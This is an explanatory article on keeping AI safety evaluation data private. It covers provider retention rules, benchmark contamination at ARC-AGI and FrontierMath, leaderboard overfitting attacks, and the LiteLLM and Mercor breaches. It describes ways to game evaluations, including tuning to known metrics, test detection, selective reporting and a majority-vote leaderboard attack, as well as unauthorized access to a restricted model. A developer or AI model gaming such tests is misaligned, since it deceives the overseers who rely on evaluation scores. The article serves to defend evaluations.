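# Running AI safety evaluations without leaking sensitive test data or model outputs

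## What an evaluation can expose, and to whom

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do harm, or tends to. The developer, the company that owns the model, runs many of these tests itself. Others come from an outside evaluator, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or an auditing firm. The evaluator has a test set, made up of questions or tasks, their answers and grading rules, and the developer has the model. Each has good reasons not to share what it has with the other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and argue that current arrangements protect the developer's secrets far better than the evaluator's.

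Hosts, contractors and software suppliers that belong to neither side also handle the material.

### The path of one question

Suppose an institute is testing whether a new model can break into computer systems. One question gives the model a program with a hidden flaw and asks for a working attack. The file containing the question also records where the flaw is and how to grade a reply. This file starts out in the institute's storage and stays there as long as the institute wants to reuse the question, which may be years. Staff can read it there, and so can the cloud host, unless the institute alone holds the encryption keys.

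Test software then takes the question from the file, sends it to the model and collects the reply. Running the software on the institute's own machines isn't meant to let anyone new read the file, but the software writes its own logs and usually loads third-party code libraries, which have the same access to the file. Some developers, including OpenAI, offer the software as a hosted service. OpenAI keeps what customers put there until they delete it, and its zero-retention option does not cover that service or uploaded files.

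In most outside tests, the evaluator uses an API to send prompts to the model on its owner's servers and receives only the replies. Encryption protects each prompt only until it reaches the API gateway, the server that receives requests. The model's owner then has the prompt in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out. Other companies may also handle the prompt at the gateway. OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses. If an evaluator reaches a model through Amazon's Bedrock platform, Amazon handles the prompt too. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers some models there only to customers who let it retain their data and share it with the model's provider.

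Answering the question does not change the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so the model itself stores nothing from the exchange. The hardware may hold encrypted intermediate values to speed up similar requests, for up to 24 hours on OpenAI's systems. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool owner's retention rules apply to whatever the model sends.

The developer's logs may also expose test data. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Customers can apply to have their content excluded. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* describes a similar general rule of deletion within 30 days, with exceptions. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps data for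 at least 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its *Covered Models* applies this minimum to the Fable and Mythos models released since June 2026, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for the Fable models, but only for their own internal business applications. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained text, but a small set of approved reviewers can get access in some cases, such as when an automated system flags it. A tamper-proof log records each access.

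That last exception matters more to safety evaluators than to almost any other customer. The automated systems are designed to detect requests for working attacks, so the most sensitive questions in a test set are probably the most likely to be read by a person and kept beyond 30 days. Zero retention doesn't fully prevent this, because OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to withdraw it for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then have people review what its classifiers flag.

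Evaluators can insist on stricter terms. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, allows its private questions to be sent only to an operator who agrees to keep nothing beyond transient logs, not to train on the material and not to let anyone inspect it. Read strictly, this rules out testing a Fable model through an ordinary account. Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) promise not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. The Code is voluntary, as the Georgetown research centre CSET notes, and it leaves open whether an evaluator who accepts standard 30-day terms has given that permission. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an evaluator using a developer's API can only trust the developer's claim that it is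 not logging, so a breach would also be hard to detect.

The answer and the marking rules stay at the institute until grading, which can send them outside. A short script can mark a multiple-choice reply in-house, but an attack plan needs a judge, often another AI model, which has to receive the question, the reply and the marking rules together. If that model runs on a third company's servers, all of this material passes through another gateway and another set of logs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a similar problem for public funding agencies that score applications with an outside provider's model and may not want that provider to see their rubric. If the judge is a rival's model, the developer is exposed too, because the replies of its unreleased system end up in the rival's logs. A human grader sees the same material, and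 how long a copy stays on that person's laptop depends on the contract and on the person.

Scores then go to a results dashboard, a web page where the team compares runs. If the dashboard links each score to the full transcript, everyone with a login can read the question and the reply until someone deletes them. The published report should contain the least information because it has the most readers. *GUIGuard-Bench* reports only aggregate figures for its private questions. Signatories of the EU Code publish summaries of their risk reports where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. But the European Commission has them keep a detailed description of their model evaluations for the regulator, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

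### What each side can lose

An evaluator obviously has to keep its questions and answers secret, but knowledge of its methods can also help a developer game the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from cues such as steering-wheel position and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer would hardly need to detect a test this way, since it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout. Knowing the metric can be enough to game the test. If an evaluator scores a harmful-content filter only on the share of harmful items it catches, the developer can raise the score by making the filter block more of everything.

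One argument against keeping tests secret from developers is that developers could help improve them. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They would still rather give evaluators more access and information than show developers the test, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. That seems right when a decision depends on the test's result, but less so for exploratory work, where nobody plans to reuse the questions.

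The developer has more to protect. The weights come first, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The architecture, training methods and training data are also sensitive, as are versions of the model without safeguards. Details of the safeguards need protection because they would help people get round them. The exact version under test can be sensitive too, because a developer may want to show evaluators one version and sell another. The outputs of an unreleased model also need protection, because a competitor could learn from them what is coming.

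A leak of any of this can do three kinds of harm. First, it can spoil the test. If questions or answers reach a model's training data, which is called contamination, the score overstates the model's ability. The developer alone can cause this, and it can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. The evaluator can recover by writing new questions, though this takes work. Second, a leak can expose trade secrets. The reader who matters here is a competitor, and a secret can't be replaced once it is out. Third, a leak can spread dangerous information, such as a working attack or a recipe for a pathogen, which any reader might misuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the last two harms as the company's reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help malicious actors and some, like compute or training information,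 is commercially sensitive.

The harm a transcript can do depends on where it is stored. In the developer's logs, it could compromise the test, but it spreads little dangerous knowledge because the developer's own model wrote the attack. On a careless contractor's laptop, the main risk is that dangerous knowledge spreads. A promise not to train on the data addresses only the risk to the test.

### Replies, internal signals and weights

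The developer's exposure also depends on how much access the evaluator has to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

Black-box access protects trade secrets fairly well but does much less to guard against dangerous outputs. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, while the weights and architecture stay hidden. This access can include a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want this version because refusals hide what the model can do, but a malicious evaluator could use it to carry out a cyberattack.

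Grey-box access adds some internal signals. The most useful for ordinary testing are log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, or piece of text. If a model gets a multiple-choice question right 30% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its replies would need to ask about 84 times to estimate that figure with a standard error of five percentage points. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can get it from one query. An evaluator who analyses enough log-probabilities can also work out details of the model, such as the width of its internal layers. Charnock and colleagues also class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities, but it leaves behind datasets and bypass methods that would help an attacker.

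White-box access gives evaluators full access to a model's internals, including its activations, gradients and safety filters. Activations are the values inside the network as it runs. Gradients measure how much the model's error would change with a small change to each weight, and training uses them to adjust the weights. This access can uncover dangerous capabilities that questions and answers miss, but it also carries the greatest risk that someone will reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights.

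The developer can provide this access without handing over a copy of the weights, either by running the evaluator's analysis on its own servers or by inviting the evaluator on site. Both options expose the evaluator's tools and questions to the developer, which is the objection Bucknall and colleagues raise against most existing proposals for deeper access. The evaluator could instead take the weights away and test in private, but this doesn't seem to happen with frontier models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form in order to protect a benchmark.

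The developer usually chooses the level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to the API and dependent on developers' discretion, and Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, says companies grant pre-release access voluntarily. A company can therefore refuse an evaluator's request for better privacy terms.

### The mutual privacy problem, defined

Bucknall and colleagues describe the problem using sets. The model owner, M, and the evaluator, E, know the sets of information I_M and I_E, which may overlap. Each has a private subset, P_M or P_E, that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M or R_E, of information that the other knows and may have to supply for the evaluation, so R_E is a subset of I_M and R_M is a subset of I_E.

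There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E have any items in common, or if P_E and R_M do. If both pairs do, the problem is mutual.

By the paper's definitions, a non-empty P_M ∩ R_E means that the evaluator needs something the model owner keeps private. The paper's explanation reverses the two parties, but this doesn't affect the mathematics.

For the institute and its hacking question, the sets might look like this:

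- P_M = {weights, log-probabilities, helpful-only version}
- R_E = {version identifier, helpful-only version}
- P_E = {questions, answers, grading rules}
- R_M = {questions, evaluator's security practices}

Here the evaluation would expose one thing each side wants to protect. The evaluator would get access to the developer's helpful-only version of the model, and the developer would see the evaluator's questions. The version identifier isn't a problem, since an arbitrary code can identify a version without describing it.

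The developer requires the questions because reading the prompts is the easiest way to check that the institute is not misusing a model without safeguards. The paper counts assurances as information, so "questions" in R_M can be replaced with "assurance that every prompt belongs to the agreed test". P_E ∩ R_M then becomes empty, provided a person or system can give that assurance without showing the developer the prompts. A trusted intermediary might do it, or a secure enclave, which is a hardware-protected part of a computer designed to keep its operator from reading the contents. The helpful-only version remains in dispute, but the conflict now runs in only one direction, and a contract may be enough to settle it.

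The definition covers only M and E, and P_M and P_E list only what each wants to keep from the other. It leaves out Cloudflare, the cloud host, the grading company and the contractor with the laptop. Even if an institute and a developer agreed on how to protect each other's private items, the questions could still leak through a grader's account. To cover the whole path, one would have to give each intermediary k its own set I_k and check which private items have ended up in it.

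## Private benchmarks sent through a developer's API

A benchmark is a test set that evaluators use to compare many models, so its owner needs the questions to stay useful for years. Testing an open-weight model poses little risk of exposing the questions, because the evaluator can download the published weights and run the test on its own machines. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves, and these decrypt every prompt. The developer, which has the most to gain from knowing the questions, therefore sees them, and the benchmark's owner has to decide which ones to show and on what terms.

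### ARC-AGI's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles are harmless, but they raise the same problem as the private prompts of a safety benchmark such as AILuminate. The Foundation publishes its rules for handling the puzzles.

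ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks, 100 semi-private ones and 100 private ones. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but the ARC Prize Foundation has sent them to commercial APIs. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's competition, therefore treats them as at risk of leaking. The private tasks have never been sent to an API.

ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each hidden set. A solver tested on the private set must run without internet access, on four graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each, for at most 12 hours. This excludes every model available only through an API. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3, for example, was tested only on the semi-private set. Models that can run on the private set must be fairly small, and they have little time for each puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) estimates that the open model Qwen3.8-27B can generate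 about 62,000 tokens per puzzle in the time allowed. That is enough for only one long attempt, although the rules permit two.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models behind an API, and 55 fully private ones for the Foundation's competition. Only a few partners ever receive the fully private games. Hidden games outnumber public ones by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

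The Foundation changed the balance because it had concluded that secrecy alone wasn't protecting the earlier tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper, describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The developer could repeat this for millions of puzzles. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, the model has practised for them without anyone leaking a question. The Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which referred to colours by ARC's own number code in its reasoning ("Green (3)", "Magenta (6)") although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This suggests that Gemini's training data contained plenty of ARC material, but it doesn't show that a semi-private task leaked,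 because the public tasks use the same code. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones.

Testing one model can mean sending the hidden games many times. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort under two setups, for a total of twelve runs. The best scores were 62.7% with a standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations.

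To limit the damage from this exposure, ARC Prize requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider it tests and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also turns off web search during tests, since a model's search queries could leak a puzzle onto the web.

### What zero retention covers

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it won't keep prompts or replies after processing a request and that its staff can't review them. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic similarly promises not to store either after returning the reply. Customers need the company's approval in both cases, and there are several exceptions.

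The zero-retention agreement doesn't cover some features. Batch processing lets a researcher send thousands of questions at once, but Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days and OpenAI keeps it until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's API doesn't block features like this for zero-retention customers, so one careless line of code can put a whole test set into storage. The agreement also doesn't cover Anthropic's web console, where a researcher might well paste a question to see why a run failed.

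Avoiding these features can lower a model's score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that combines several models and relies partly on tools for writing and running code. It scored 76.1% on the public tasks at $19.69 per task, and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task. Land attributes part of the difference to the zero-retention rule, although the two sets of tasks also differ.

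Abuse monitoring is a bigger exception for safety evaluators because their questions are likely to be flagged. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years, even under zero retention. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that do the flagging.

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because Anthropic would have stored the hidden questions for at least 30 days, according to the newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

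Courts can override a deletion policy too. In 2025, during a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, including material OpenAI would normally have deleted within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order didn't affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had stored none of their data. OpenAI no longer had to keep new data after September 26, 2025, but a month later it still held some data from April to September of that year. An evaluator who had used an ordinary account that summer couldn't count on their data being deleted within 30 days.

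Both companies are now developing ways to monitor misuse across many requests without keeping the text where their staff can read it. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, stores the text on the customer's infrastructure or encrypts it with the customer's keys, and OpenAI receives only a signal giving the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which flags go to the customer's staff. These systems would remove much of the storage problem, although OpenAI could still infer from the signal roughly what a secret test is about.

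An evaluator can check the contract, the account settings and a few outward signs, such as the error Anthropic's API returns if a zero-retention customer calls Fable 5 without permission. These checks don't prove that no log exists, and Trask and colleagues add that even a developer with a sincere no-logging policy could accidentally train on the questions.

Benchmark owners therefore look for signs of a leak in the scores. ARC Prize compares each model's results on public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, a narrowing gap could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap is harder to interpret on ARC-AGI-3 because the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the Foundation's paper describes them as easier. If the policy is right, a leak would widen the gap. A leak also can't raise a model's score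 much once it reaches 99.9% on the hidden games, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

### FrontierMath and its hold-out set

OpenAI funded the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, and received most of the problems and solutions, so it didn't need to recover them from its logs. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%, when other models scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch disclosed the funding only that day because its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the funding. Epoch apologised and later promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

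In its reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material and pointed out that AI labs benefit from uncontaminated tests. That argument is reasonable, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. A hold-out set, which the developer hasn't seen, would give them something to check, but Epoch was still building one in January 2025, so it couldn't yet vouch for o3's score.

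By early 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. Epoch tested two OpenAI models and compared the results, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Model and tier | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions Epoch held out |
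|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the hold-out sets are small. With 53 held-out problems, the gap in Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, so a real advantage of ten points could easily be missed. In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Seeing a problem in advance shouldn't make a model worse at it, so either this is chance or the held-out problems are easier. If they are easier, that could hide a modest benefit from exposure.

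### How much contamination raises a score

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of contamination in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026). They trained dozens of language models from scratch, adding different numbers of copies of the test set from MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark, to the training text. The models then had to write out solutions instead of choosing from a list. Scores rose with model size and with the number of copies, sharply at around 100 copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

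The researchers also measured each model's loss on the test set, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. For each number of copies R, they fitted the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computing power used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Fitting it separately for each R shows how far the copies themselves lower the loss, apart from the effect of a longer or larger training run.

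A leak through API logs would probably involve far fewer than 100 copies of the test. If OpenAI had kept all twelve of GPT-6 Astra's semi-private runs, it would have had twelve copies of the games, with the model's own moves but no answer key. An accidental leak should therefore do much less damage than deliberate training on the test. A few copies could still do harm, because frontier models are far larger than any researchers can afford to train by the dozen, and larger models gain more from each copy.

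Contamination was already common in earlier models. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

Selective reporting can also make a developer's score misleading, even without contamination. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that one frontier lab had tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, and then published only the top score. If all the variants were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Publishing every result addresses this problem, but hiding the questions does not.

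### What a score gives away

Someone who can submit many times can do much better than picking the luckiest result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a leaderboard. Suppose the test has n yes-or-no questions. An attacker who has never seen any of them can:

1. submit k lists of random answers;
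2. keep the lists that score above 50%;
3. submit a new list with the majority answer to each question among the lists kept.

A random list gets about half the questions right, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). If it scores above 50%, its chance of being right on any particular question is slightly better than even, at about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. The majority vote combines this small advantage across roughly k/2 lists. On each question, the right answer leads by an amount that grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only with √k. As long as k is well below n, the final list scores about

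1/2 + 0.22 √(k/n).

With 1,000 questions and 400 random lists, that comes to about 64%, although the attacker would still get 50% on new questions. Publishing the best of the 400 lists would give about 55%. The attacker would learn all this from the scores, so even a perfect no-logging policy wouldn't help.

A developer that adjusts its model, reruns the same private test and keeps any change that raises the score is fitting the model to the test. Submitting random answers can do this in a similar way, though AI developers don't usually do that. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests to adjust their models this way. Statistics agencies have a related problem when someone subtracts one published result from another to uncover information that neither reveals alone.

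Competition organisers have often tried to prevent such attacks by rounding scores and limiting submissions, which Blum and Hardt call poorly understood heuristics. Their alternative, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin, η, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of η. If the new score doesn't beat the previous best by that margin, the Ladder shows the old score again. With a margin of ten percentage points, all 400 random lists in the example would almost certainly come back as 50%, so the attacker could not tell which to keep.

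The Ladder works because it limits how much the attacker can learn. A test of n questions can score H submissions, all fixed in advance, to within about √(log H / n). Attackers don't fix their submissions in advance, but each new one can depend only on the scores they have seen. Under the Ladder, the displayed score can rise at most about 1/η times, so there are relatively few sequences of scores an attacker could see, and log H is only about log(kn)/η. Setting the margin equal to the error then gives an error of roughly

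(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, so extra attempts help the attacker very little. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. For 1,000 questions and 400 submissions, the formula gives an error bound of about 23 percentage points before constant factors, and both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 have far fewer questions. A wide margin also hides real improvements. Someone with several accounts can also collect several sets of scores, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

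Organisers can avoid much of this by giving no feedback on the test that decides the result. ARC Prize showed semi-private scores during its 2025 competition but chose the winners by their private scores. Entrants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. Models behind an API can't take part, because the private test runs offline.

### Errors in hidden tests

Keeping a test secret also keeps outsiders from finding its mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 of the original 350. All the scores rose and the rankings stayed much the same, which suggests that correct answers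 had been marked wrong because of errors in the old answer key. The scores in the table above all predate the correction.

Many people can read a public benchmark and report wrong answers, whereas FrontierMath had only Epoch, its contributors and OpenAI to do so. Epoch found two faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, but the benchmark had been in use for well over a year before the full review. The same kind of error would be worse in a dangerous-capability test. If the answer key marks a working attack as a failure, the model looks safer than it is, and the developer may release it on that basis.

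Publishing a sample of a test's problems helps outsiders judge its style and difficulty, but doesn't let them check the remaining problems. Epoch has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 current problems. A panel of three academics reviews ARC Prize's methods and security practices, though not every result.

Epoch has also made a mathematics benchmark public. It contains 68 problems that nobody was known to have solved as of August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised a solution. As people publish solutions, Epoch can leave those problems out when comparing newer models. This approach wouldn't suit a test of weapons knowledge, because publishing the questions could itself help someone cause harm.

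## The Mercor breach and access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

A zero-retention agreement binds only the developer. In the spring of 2026, attackers targeted the AI industry's suppliers instead, starting with the free software that many of those suppliers use.

One such tool is LiteLLM, a library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in a single format. An evaluator comparing ten models would otherwise have to write separate code for each developer's API. LiteLLM needs an access key for every service it calls, and it also handles the questions and the replies. Some teams run it as a gateway, a shared server that all their requests pass through. A gateway may hold the whole team's keys and, if logging is on, a record of everything the team has sent.

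A thief with those keys can pose as the evaluator. Depending on what a key permits, the thief might run up the evaluator's bill, read files the evaluator has stored with the provider, or query an unreleased model that the developer had opened only to that evaluator. A stolen cloud password can be worse, since it may give access to the stored test set. Encrypting the test set doesn't help if the stolen account has permission to decrypt it.

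### The tampered LiteLLM release

At 10:39 UTC on March 24, 2026, attackers published a tampered version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install libraries. Thirteen minutes later, they published a second. Both contained code that sent the attackers passwords and access keys from the computers it ran on. Security researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

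Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, trace the breach in *Security Townhall Updates* to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code for vulnerabilities. TeamPCP had already tampered with Trivy. LiteLLM hadn't locked Trivy to a specific version, and it ran the scanner in the same environment as the rest of its release process, where the scanner could read long-lived publishing passwords.

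Accounts differ on how long the tampered versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, whose engineer raised the alarm, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads in *LiteLLM Hack*. Both times are too short, because the engineer's log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* shows a fresh copy downloaded from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also puts the first warning at 79 minutes, and it puts the quarantine, which blocked further downloads, at 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would be about 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours.

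PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. Its download count also fits that figure. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the tampered versions. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, people would have installed all versions of LiteLLM only 68,000 times in 40 minutes.

An institute checking whether the attack reached it would have missed about 70% of the time the tampered versions were available if it searched its records only for the 46-minute period. LiteLLM tells users to check any installation made up to 16:00 that day, which is safer than relying on its estimate.

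Many people who installed the tampered versions probably didn't know they were using LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 88% of them would have allowed a tampered version to be installed. MLflow and Arize Phoenix, which teams use to record and assess model outputs, can also install LiteLLM.

Later findings widened the period further. In August 2026, several security companies published analyses of files that TeamPCP had apparently collected in the wider campaign. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that collection began on March 19 through Trivy, and that 95% of the 2,188 organisations in the data appear there before March 24. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that 157 organisations had leaked OpenAI keys. Kurmi's employer and SOCRadar both sell security services, and SOCRadar warns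 that the data shows potential exposure, not confirmed break-ins. But an evaluator that had never installed LiteLLM would still have had to check whether it or any of its suppliers had run Trivy that week.

### What attackers took from Mercor

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce and judge material that AI companies use to train and evaluate models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the start of April, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It said that it had acted quickly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were examining it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

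The larger claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang with an incentive to exaggerate, which said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples, which TechCrunch described as apparent Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos that seemed to show Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, and Mercor didn't answer specific questions about the gang's claims.

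WIRED first reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, and a Meta spokesman then confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that it had done so and was investigating, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also reported investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested that the breach might have exposed how the leading companies train their models. Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal. Meta's pause isn't evidence that its own data leaked, since a customer might pause simply because it doesn't yet know what it has lost.

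On June 25, Mercor (2026) announced that the investigation was complete and confirmed that the tampered LiteLLM release had affected the company. Mercor also acknowledged in an incident notice that the breach compromised its clients' and customers' sensitive personal data, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

It is much less clear whether the attackers got any evaluation material. None of the samples TechCrunch described was a test set. The unconfirmed reports that Nolan mentions refer to customers' "datasets" and secret projects, which could be for either training or evaluation. The same item can often serve for both, because a specialist writes a task, a good answer and rules for marking other answers, and the developer can then train a model on it or hold it back as a test.

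Stolen training data could help a competitor catch up, but the original owner could still use it. A stolen test question could cause contamination, and the owner may never find out. The owner then has to choose between retiring the test and continuing to rely on it, without knowing whether it is still secret.

A contractor's computer could also hold test material that nobody meant to keep. Plaintiffs in one of several lawsuits against Mercor allege that the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims in the lawsuits and calls them speculative. If the allegation is true and the monitoring captured what was on the screen, the recordings would include any confidential question a contractor was working on.

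### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model it was withholding from the public. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) lists Apple and Goldman Sachs among them. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a handful of other people had been using the model since its launch. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. According to Fortune's summary (2026), the group combined this access with knowledge of Anthropic's past naming practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor.

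Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of effects on its core systems. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but checking that would require access to the logs.

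These reports describe people using the model, and none mentions stolen weights. That limits the damage, because Anthropic can cut off an account but can't recall a copied file. The case is still worrying for outside evaluators, because developers often give them unreleased models in a similar way, through special accounts and separate environments, and sometimes without the public version's safeguards.

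If Bloomberg's account is right, the most useful information leaked from Mercor may have been the developer's naming convention. Few companies would think to list a naming convention as a secret. In the notation of Bucknall and colleagues, it belonged in the developer's private set P_M, but it was also in the supplier's set I_k, where no one treated it as sensitive. Arbitrary names would have been harder for the group to guess, but they don't replace checking the identity of whoever requests access.

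A supplier can also cause problems without any attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found a test environment that was wrongly configured because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a security company it works with on evaluations. Software checks might not catch such a mistake, because each side may believe the other has set things up as agreed. A written specification would help, and so would a trial run in which testers attempt whatever the environment is supposed to prevent.

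### Supplier controls and their limits

The simplest protection against a tampered release is to avoid installing new versions automatically. A lock file lists the exact version of every library a program uses, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, used fixed versions, so the attack didn't affect it. The fingerprint matters because attackers can change what a version label refers to. TeamPCP did this to 76 of the 77 labels on one of Trivy's components, so a user who had chosen an old version by its label could still get the tampered code.

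A lock file protects only the project that uses it. The FutureSearch engineer's own code was restricted to an old, safe version of LiteLLM, but an add-on to the engineer's code editor fetched the latest release, which had been tampered with, onto the same laptop. An evaluator could use a lock file for its test software and still have its keys stolen through another program on a researcher's laptop.

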